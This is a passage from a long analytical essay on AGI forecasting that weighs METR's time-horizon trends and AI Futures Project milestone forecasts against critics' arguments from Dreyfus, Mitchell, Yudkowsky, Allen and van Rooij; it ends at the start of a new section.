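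METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, not how long the AI works. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. The AI's chance of success also varies among five-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

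To find the doubling time, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, a 3,300-fold increase, or almost 12 doublings. The line through all the leading models gave a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

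The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's score together without changing the trend's slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's stronger professionals tended to do the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

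### From a doubling time to a forecast

If H0 is the horizon today and d is the doubling time, the horizon after a time t is:

H = H0 × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 the best horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. December 2026 is 13 months later. With a doubling time of seven months, that is 13/7 or 1.86 doublings, which multiplies five hours by 3.6 and gives 18 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months it is 3.6 doublings, which multiplies five hours by 12 and gives 61. The gap widens further out:

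| Doubling time | Horizon in December 2026 | Reaches a working month (167 hours) | Reaches a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 18 hours | late 2028 | late 2030 |
| 4.5 months | 37 hours | late 2027 | early 2029 |
| 3.6 months | 61 hours | mid-2027 | mid-2028 |

Forecasters have good reason to take the faster rates seriously. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time for horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its test to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new results, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, up from about 3.3-fold a year under METR's old estimate.

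Cotra, who now works at METR, had to choose between these rates when she made her forecasts for 2026. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run rate implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. On January 14 she raised this to 24 hours in case the recent speed-up was real, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. In February METR estimated the horizon of the new Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The best measured horizon had more than doubled in two and a half months and was already half her forecast for December.

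The 95% interval around those 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean almost no progress since November, and the high end would already be past Cotra's 80th percentile for the year. METR's test had too few hard tasks left to narrow this range. Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, but she thought it no longer plausible that AI would still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and her new guess was over 100 hours. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

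METR then added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Relying on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, Cotra's January forecast was too low and her March guess looks too high, although the year is not over. Extending the old seven-month trend from November 2025 gives about 16 hours for November 2026, while the 3.6-month trend gives about 50. This is a rough comparison because the tests differ, but the faster trend clearly fits better.

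### How the AI Futures Project turns trends into dates

The best-known attempt to convert a time horizon, such as 40 hours, into a date for AGI comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland. In April 2025 they published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. They now forecast several milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" meets a higher bar, where the company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers with no AI.

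The group's original method started from METR's horizons. The forecasters chose the horizon an automated coder would need. They then estimated how much "effective compute" (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) a model would need to reach that horizon, and projected when a company would have that much. The projection accounts for AI helping with research, which makes effective compute grow faster.

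*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed less help from AI along the way. Over the next year the dates moved back toward the present:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
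| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | probably in 2027 | probably in 2027 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mainly to METR's larger test and to new models that stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four-month doubling, cutting the requirement to a third brings the date forward by about six months. So perhaps a third of the shift in his forecast came from lowering the requirement rather than from the measured trend.

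By August the group had lost some confidence in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave two reasons. Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would do, and people disagreed about how far growth would speed up. They added two other trends, the revenue of the leading AI company and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes programmers at the AI companies. They preferred uplift, and a simple version of the method needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's were:

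- Programmers work 2 times as fast with AI as without it.
- The extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months.
- An automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20.

The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The starting value is the least certain of the three numbers. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI made them four times as fast, while a METR study found that it made developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. If the starting value is 1.2 times and Kokotajlo's other numbers stay the same, the automated coder arrives in May 2029, and if it is 1.04 times, the coder arrives in spring 2030.

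Kokotajlo found it striking that his estimates from horizons, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he guessed the inputs to all three. Lifland's range was much wider, with a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

The largest change came in November, and its main cause was a report on Anthropic's rate of progress rather than a new point on any of these curves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines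 Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from these figures that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given that less than a 4% chance by November.

They responded by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress this much. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations, several of which ignored further feedback, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters concluded that the milestone would probably come in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

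The forecasters were right to take a failed prediction seriously, but the February date deserves little weight. A model that assigned less than a 4% chance to the present situation has something wrong with it, and the few simulations that matched the present may share the fault. When the forecasters also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later. They acknowledged that they had published quickly and could not say with confidence why the model had failed. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agreed that timelines should shorten but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. It noted that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift the forecast dates dramatically.

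Anyone who uses METR's curve to predict when AGI will arrive assumes that the growth will continue, that the tasks measure general ability, and that reaching a particular time horizon amounts to AGI.

### Whether the growth will continue

An exponential curve fits the horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. But an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, also looks exponential in its early part. METR points out that fitting an S-curve before any slowdown appears is hopeless, because very small changes in the data produce very different ceilings. The past fit therefore can't show how long the growth will last, and forecasters have to look at its causes instead.

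One cause is that AI companies have bought more computing power every year, but they cannot increase their spending at the same rate forever. Another is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when it completes a task. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent speed-up largely to this. As long as reinforcement learning uses a small share of a company's computing power, the company can expand it very quickly by moving computing power from other work. Once the share is large, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. The commentary therefore predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, though its median estimate was still three years to AGI. The latest doubling time, 3.6 months, shows no slowdown yet.

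Automation of AI research has the opposite effect, and Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely to speed the trend up. Greenblatt's post, also published by Redwood Research, extended a 170-day doubling time from August 2025 and projected that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. He expected automation to start speeding up research substantially around then, and growth in computing power to start slowing near the end of the four years. That period contains 8.6 doublings at his rate. If each doubling took 3.6 months instead, they would take 31 months and end in early 2028, leaving less time for a slowdown in spending to interfere.

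### Whether software tasks measure general ability

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can check the answers. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks in their study on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their success rate was rising about as fast on these as on cleaner ones. METR has also found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. AI companies have concentrated on these two fields, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers.

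The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI, even within software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people two minutes are barely easier for AI than tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This made some of the growth in time horizons before 2025 easier to achieve, but not the growth since then, because o3 was already well past 30 minutes. Outside software, the measure can fail altogether. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI fails at some simple spatial puzzles but quickly finishes other jobs that would take a person an extremely long time.

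The answer also depends on which people METR times. When Kwa and colleagues tried tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the staff's times predicted. A horizon of one week is therefore closer to a week's work by a new hire than by an experienced employee.

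Trend-based optimists have a strong reply to much of this. If METR's tests overstate the horizon on real work by a constant factor, the forecast date moves back only by the time the horizon takes to grow by that factor. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's 80% horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and found the companies' horizons 33 and 41 times shorter. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is a delay of a year and a half, which is too short to support a forecast of 2050. But the reply works only if horizons on real work grow as fast as horizons on tests. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

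### Which horizon would count as AGI

Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, 167 hours, as their target. They cited the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that an AI that could outperform most experts at any task they were given a month to do would exceed people at writing large programs, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. They added that new employees start to be useful after about a month. Their central estimate for reaching this target, on software tasks only, was mid-2029. Kokotajlo had set the requirement for an automated coder at three years of work, about 36 times as long. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach his target three years after the one-month target, and at 3.6 months per doubling it would take 19 months. The choice of target matters less when the trend is faster, which is one reason people who believe in fast trends tend to make similar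 forecasts.

There may be no right number, since an AGI could have an infinite time horizon, as Kwa and colleagues note. Cotra explains how this might happen. Five people can't usefully share the work of fixing one small bug, but a team can split up a year-long project, and most year-long projects are collections of shorter ones. An AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks might then handle a project of any size, with some copies planning and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on large projects rely on a shared understanding of the whole project that they never write down. Splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs this understanding might itself take two months.

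Her argument implies that AI could make the final advance to long projects very quickly, but only in work that it can already do in smaller pieces. A year-long horizon in programming would therefore not meet the LEAP panel's definition of AGI, which covers every desk job.

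## The case that minds are harder to build than optimists think

Optimists predict what machines will soon do from what they can already do. Newell and Simon started from a program that solved logic exercises, and today's forecasters start from programs that finish a week of software work. Critics have answered that a particular demonstration is weak evidence about how near AGI is. A person can accept this claim and still expect AGI soon for other reasons. Critics have often moved, without adding evidence, from this claim to the bolder one that AGI must be far off. That is also a forecast, so it needs as much support as an optimist's date.

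### The driverless cars of 2020

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI, and opens with forecasts that had just failed. In 2015 *The Guardian* predicted that from 2020 its readers would be permanent back-seat drivers. A year later *Business Insider* predicted 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million cars with full self-driving software within a year. Mitchell also quotes a warning from Drew McDermott, who at a 1984 panel on AI winters imagined funding collapsing five years later because "autonomous vehicles fail to roll".

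The cars did arrive, but late and in small numbers. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. By the end of 2025 it had about 2,500 cars in several US cities; *Business Insider* had predicted 4,000 times as many for 2020. Tesla started a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and the cars it sold to the public that year still needed a driver to supervise them. The optimists were badly wrong about the date and the scale, but anyone who concluded in 2020 that machines could not learn to drive was also wrong.

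In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a 2,800-mile trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers worked the pedals. The trip made self-driving cars look nearly finished, but a person still had to steer for about 50 miles. A driverless taxi has nobody to take over, and the public couldn't ride in one until 25 years later.

### Counting a success as a first step

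The first fallacy on Mitchell's list is to treat narrow and general intelligence as points on one continuum, so that any success at a narrow task counts as a step toward AGI. The objection goes back to Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper written for RAND. The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon.

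He supported the comparison with several cases. Translation researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and many of them thought a complete system was close. Over the next ten years, five US government agencies spent about $16 million on the problem, but programs still could not use context to choose the right word. In 1960, the builder of a program that proved geometry theorems predicted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they were not. Newell and Simon's chess program, which they had described as "good in the opening", lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. In each case, researchers had solved the easiest parts first, so their early progress was a poor guide to how quickly they would solve the rest.

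Mitchell gives more recent examples of the same claim. Journalists and companies described Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM's question-answering system Watson as a first step into a new era of computing, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence". Deep Blue's methods did not lead to machines with wider abilities, and Watson's led to few. But as of 2026, GPT-3's successors, which its developers built by enlarging the same type of network and training it further, do a working week's worth of programming. The comparison with the tree is a good warning against inferring too much from one success, but it doesn't help anyone predict which successes will lead further.

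Dreyfus also made the bold claim. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and argued that digital computers could handle only two of them well:

| Area | Some of his examples | What a digital computer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Trial and error in mazes, word-by-word translation | Could be programmed |
| Simple formal | Checkers, simple logic, reading a typed page | Could be programmed |
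| Complex formal | Chess, Go, proofs in areas of mathematics with no mechanical procedure | Could be programmed to a small extent |
| Non-formal | Riddles, translating ordinary language, recognizing distorted patterns | Could not be programmed |

Dreyfus argued that people process information in ways a digital computer cannot. A chess player can notice an undefended rook without checking every piece in turn. Dreyfus thought the rook stands out because the player is dimly aware of the rest of the board. Language posed a worse problem, because a word's meaning depends on the words around it, whose meanings also depend on context. A program that has to settle every meaning exactly would reason in a circle, while people leave a meaning as vague as the occasion allows. Dreyfus concluded that the boundary of what digital computers could do "is near", and that progress in the non-formal area would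 need a completely different type of machine.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, wrote the most thorough reply to Dreyfus. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert complained that Dreyfus repeatedly took the failure of one method as proof that a problem had no solution. He also said that Dreyfus had ignored the size of computers. A machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity of those of the 1950s might manage a task that had defeated them. Papert argued that the experience of seeing something at once does not show that the brain did it in one step, since his own view of a clear blue sky contained no sign of the separate cells in his retina. He also reported that a computer had beaten Dreyfus at chess while the paper was in press.

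Papert was right about all of this, and digital computers have now done well in every row of the table, including Go, mathematical proof and translation. Language models also avoid the circle that worried Dreyfus. A model starts with a rough numerical representation of each word and revises it layer by layer using the surrounding text, so it doesn't have to fully settle one word before using it to interpret another. Dreyfus had good evidence that programmers could not write down rules for using context, but he mistakenly blamed the digital computer instead of the handwritten rules.

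But Papert was overconfident too. He insisted that there was "no stagnation" in AI only five years before the Lighthill report and the first AI winter. Armstrong and colleagues judge that Dreyfus was remarkably accurate about the difficulties ahead, often for the right reasons, but was wrong to treat them as a limit on what AI could achieve. Dreyfus (1992) later took a narrower position in the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a new edition of his main book. He declared that the attempt to produce general intelligence from facts and rules had failed, but added that its failure did not prove it impossible.

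### Why chess was easier than walking

People commit Mitchell's second fallacy when they judge how hard a task is for a computer by how hard they find it. Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was "difficult or impossible". This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to improve sight and movement, so people do these things extremely well without noticing the work. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, so people are bad at it and find it hard, and a computer can overtake them with much less effort.

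Mitchell found the same mistake throughout the field's history. Simon said that everything interesting in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, about the time a person needs to recognize their mother. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a leading researcher in neural networks, wrote that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought, now or soon. DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains". The psychologist Gary Marcus answered that charades would be much harder for AI, because a player has to act, use language and guess what other people are thinking.

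The field's founders had some excuse for their optimism. Armstrong and colleagues point out that by 1955 computers were doing calculations that had required highly skilled people, so there was no obvious reason to think that reading English would be harder. But an IBM 701 of that time had a memory of 73,728 bits, so anyone who expected such machines to think was assuming that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

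Moravec's paradox has weakened since 2021. Computers now recognize faces and transcribe speech well, roughly as Ng expected, and they carry on conversations, one of Mitchell's own examples of easy things that are hard for machines. Household robots remain well behind chatbots, so the paradox still holds for much physical work. But evolution does not explain this pattern very well. Language evolved far more recently than vision, yet computers learned to recognize objects in photographs before they could hold a conversation. The supply of training data may matter more, since the internet contains a huge amount of text but almost no data on how hard a hand has to grip a wet plate.

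The paradox alone does not show that AGI is far off, and Moravec did not conclude that it was. He expected computers to become fast enough for perception, as his forecast from the retina shows. The paradox also matters less under some definitions of AGI. The LEAP panel's definition covers only the non-physical tasks in a job, so AI could meet it without being able to wash a plate.

### Programs named after the mind

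A programmer can make a program look intelligent by giving its parts impressive names. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called such names "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who labels a program's main loop UNDERSTAND assumes that the program understands, which is what the researcher has to show. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince people that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

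*Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, gives one of McDermott's examples of misleading names in AI programs. Programs of the time stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). Changing the second label to give IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073) makes it clear that the program knows almost nothing about happiness. McDermott also thought the name "General Problem Solver" had caused needless excitement, and suggested "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead. He was criticizing his own field, not predicting that it would fail. Near the end of his paper, he said that most AI workers were responsible people who produced good work, and that other fields probably had faults as bad.

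This is Mitchell's third fallacy, and she found many later cases. An IBM executive said that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and the company wrote on its website that Watson "understands context and nuance in seven languages". After one match, AlphaGo's lead researcher said the program "thought it would win". Even the terms "neural network" and "machine learning" suggest that these systems resemble brains and human learning more closely than they do.

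She extended the criticism to benchmarks, which researchers name after the skill they hope to measure. Programs had beaten human scores on benchmarks named after question answering, reading comprehension and general language understanding, and news outlets announced that computers were becoming better than people at reading. But each test covered only a narrow version of the skill, and on many of them a program could find the right answers by using statistical patterns in that test's questions, without learning to read more broadly.

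Experts may know that such words are shorthand, but Mitchell argues that the words can still influence how they judge their own systems. McDermott's test is less damaging to current AI than it was to the programs of 1976, because changing the names does not change what a program can do. The HAPPINESS program looked impressive only because of its labels, but a language model that fixes a fault in a large program would be just as useful under the name G0034. Its internal parts are billions of numbers that it learned in training, and they have no English names.

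In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a public discussion in spring 2025, Narayanan and Mitchell considered the newer "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Mitchell said that even calling these steps a "chain of thought" treats the machine as a person. She also warned that passing a bar exam doesn't show that a system can do the other things people expect of a lawyer. Both warnings are reasons to look for better evidence, but they don't establish how far away AGI is.

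### Whether a mind needs a body

Mitchell's fourth fallacy is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. Newell and Simon held that a system that manipulates symbols has everything it needs for general intelligence, and later researchers who replaced symbols with neural networks also ignored the body. Mitchell quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of these networks, who thought that a machine would probably need trillions of connections, like the brain, to understand documents at a human level. He expected hardware engineers to provide them.

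Mitchell draws her evidence from several fields. Neuroscientists have found that the brain's systems for thinking are closely linked to those for sensing and moving. Linguists have found that people describe abstract ideas in physical terms, as when they speak of a high price or a warm welcome. Psychologists argue that emotions and social life help make intelligence possible. Mitchell uses this evidence to question the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, because she doubts that a system could be so intelligent without any human common sense. Her objection concerns an AGI's goals, so it has little bearing on when one will arrive.

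If intelligence needs a body, feelings and a childhood, AGI must be far off, because the leading AI companies are not building anything like that. But the evidence is about how people think, and it does not show that every intelligent system must work the same way. Language models have no bodies and learned mainly from text, and they now do skilled work that Mitchell's argument gave no reason to expect. Networks with a trillion connections existed by 2025 and could answer detailed questions about long documents, so Hinton guessed well.

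Mitchell partly anticipated this reply. In a footnote, she says that machines working among people will need people's basic knowledge, including what infants know about objects, space and other people. That is a weaker requirement, because a machine might get this knowledge without a body. She wrote in 2021 that no one knew how to give it to machines. Language models have since acquired a good deal of it from text, although unevenly.

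By 2025 Mitchell's objections had changed. In a discussion with Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, she said that AI systems lacked metacognition, the awareness of what one knows and how sure one is of it, and episodic memory, the memory of one's own experiences. In one example, ChatGPT was told to draw a room with no elephant, drew an elephant, and said there was none. The chatbot had passed the request to a separate image generator and could not see the result. Narayanan mentioned that Google and OpenAI had just released systems that seemed to avoid this problem, and Mitchell replied that she now had to update her talk every three days.

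She also said that heavy investment in AI with little profit so far reminded her of the conditions before earlier AI winters. In 2021 she expected the cycle of booms and winters to continue, but no winter has come in the five years since. Her case against hype is still sound, but listing what AI lacks has not been a good way to predict how long it will lack those things.

### Minds with many parts

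Mitchell mostly criticizes how people judge existing machines, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the search for a theory of the mind. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he argued that AI researchers suffered from "physics envy". Physicists have repeatedly explained many phenomena with one simple law, so AI researchers looked for a single process, such as deduction or parallel computing, that would explain intelligence. Each project tested one idea, and when it did not produce a mind, the next project replaced it with another.

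He thought this was bound to fail because of how evolution works. Evolution cannot plan, so it adds new parts to whatever is already there, and the result has no reason to be simple. He calls the mind it produced a supersystem, meaning many specialized parts that depend on one another. He compares an essential part of the mind to the heart, which supports everything an animal does, including chasing prey, by supplying oxygen to the whole body. An animal without a heart would die, not just slow down. Similarly, a mind missing an essential part may fail to work at all instead of being slightly less intelligent.

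Yudkowsky described the mind in five levels, each built from the one below:

1. Code, or in people the nerve cells.
2. Sensory modalities, such as vision.
3. Concepts, which a mind forms from sensory experience.
4. Thoughts, which combine concepts.
5. Deliberation, a sequence of thoughts that solves a problem or makes a plan.

On this account, researchers who began with logic had started near the top and left out what the upper levels depend on. He accepted that they might have found a simpler replacement for the senses, but they had just assumed that the senses did not matter. He advised assuming that the problem is "always harder and deeper than it looks", even after allowing for this rule.

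Yudkowsky did not conclude from this argument that AGI is far off. He thought human designers had an advantage over evolution because they can plan several parts together. They might first build a crude but complete mind, which could then help improve itself.

His argument is convincing against the General Problem Solver, but it has done worse as advice on how to build AI. A language model has one repeated structure and learns mainly by predicting the next word, then through further training with rewards. Nobody designed separate levels for concepts and deliberation. Researchers who study these networks have found some specialized parts that formed during training, so a defender could say that the finished system is complex after all. But this defense abandons his practical claim that designers would have to work out the parts themselves.

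Yudkowsky's own example of evolution suggests how this could happen. Natural selection is a simple process that produced a very complex mind without understanding anything. Training a neural network is also a simple process that can produce a complex result. He came close to saying so in 2002, when he wrote that neural networks can learn any problem where performance improves smoothly enough "relative to available computing power". He did not think this would be enough for general intelligence, but computing power has since grown enormously.

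### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves did give a date. Kurzweil had predicted that the singularity would arrive around 2045, and in 2011 they argued in *Technology Review* that it would not. Their article, which *Existential risk from AI* excerpts, says that it will be "a very long time coming". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the steps of the argument:

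1. Human-level AI needs new software as well as faster hardware.
2. To get the software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch.
3. Understanding the brain in enough detail by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of scientific progress.

Allen and Greaves thought progress was more likely to slow than to accelerate, because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they usually need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to explain it. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes a passage in which they add that evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job, so the brain is not like a computer made of billions of identical parts. Each discovery therefore makes the remaining work look larger. They also argued that building a program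 from scratch would first require a scientific understanding of human thought, so the brake would apply to that approach too.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book he was criticizing. He repeated his argument from the genome and denied that software improves slowly. As evidence, he cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, an improvement of 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. But the programmers were solving a mathematical problem that had already been stated exactly, so their progress is weak evidence of how fast researchers will find software for a task that nobody can specify.

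Within days, Lincoln Cannon, a writer on technology and religion, identified the weak point in Allen and Greaves's argument. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), he argued that engineers can model a system without understanding it. He was thinking of brain scanning, which has not produced a mind, but his objection also applies to AI that learns from data. The progress since 2011 has come from building AI from scratch, without the prior understanding of human thought that Allen and Greaves considered necessary.

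The slow progress of brain science is no longer a good reason to expect slow progress in AI. Neuroscience may well have a complexity brake, as the long struggle to explain the roundworm suggests. Allen and Greaves could still be right about 2045, even if their argument is bad.

Allen and Greaves's argument would be stronger if they applied the complexity brake to AI research itself. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Ideas had become harder to find, as Allen and Greaves would expect, but chip density kept doubling for decades because companies hired more researchers. To forecast a slowdown in AI, a critic would have to show that the difficulty of research will grow faster than the research effort, including the research done by AI.

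### A proof that learning a mind is intractable

The boldest argument of this type is mathematical. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, a 2024 paper by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues, contains a proof that learning human-like behavior from data is intractable. This means that the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, so even an enormous computer would be too slow for large cases.

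They imagine an engineer with ideal conditions, who can use any learning method and has error-free examples of human behavior. Each example pairs a situation, written as a string of n bits, with something a person might do in it. The engineer has to find a program of limited length that acts in a human-like way more often than random choice would:

chance that the program's behavior is human-like ≥ chance level + ε

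Here ε is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, but not too quickly. The program only has to beat guessing by this margin, not imitate a person convincingly. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. They made the requirement weak on purpose, because if even this is intractable, then real AGI must be harder.

To prove it, they use a reduction, which shows that anyone who could solve one problem quickly could also solve another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and is promised that one of two things is true. Either a short program exists that predicts every label, or no short program does meaningfully better than guessing. The task is to tell which. It rests on a 2022 result by the complexity theorist Shuichi Hirahara, and it is "NP-hard", which means that a fast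 method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that most experts believe have none. Nobody has proved that belief. The reduction goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each string of bits as a situation and its label as the human behavior.
3. Run the fast method on these examples and test the program it produces on new ones.
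4. If the program beats guessing, a perfect program must exist. If it does not, there is none, because the method would have found something better than chance.
5. This solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is almost certainly impossible. So the fast method for AI-by-Learning does not exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that any AI built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent ability of a human mind. They also rejected claims that AGI will inevitably arrive soon. They still want cognitive scientists to use AI to test theories of thinking, without mistaking its products for minds.

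Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied later that year that step 2 of the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. Perfect-vs-Chance is hard because it includes every possible pattern of labels, including some that mathematicians have constructed to be almost impossible to find. The proof assumes that any of these patterns could be human behavior. But people do not behave in every possible way, so a learning method for AGI needs to work only on the patterns they do produce.

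A hard problem can have easy cases. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard in general, but if all the cities lie on a circle, the shortest route just follows the circle. Van Rooij and colleagues did not show that human behavior is one of the hard cases. If the situations are photographs and the behavior is saying "cat" or "dog", their reasoning would also show that no computer can learn to tell cats from dogs, but ordinary phones do this.

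Guerzhoy names two barriers to repairing the proof. Somebody would first have to define "human-like" precisely enough to determine which patterns of behavior count. The repaired proof would also have to account for the learning system's inductive bias, or tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Children are a good reason to take the second barrier seriously. They learn to act like the adults around them from a limited number of examples, presumably because they are born with a bias toward the right patterns. A proof that AGI is out of reach would have to show that no neural network can have a good enough bias, and the theorem about arbitrary data does not address that.

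## The case that AI will advance quickly but change the world slowly

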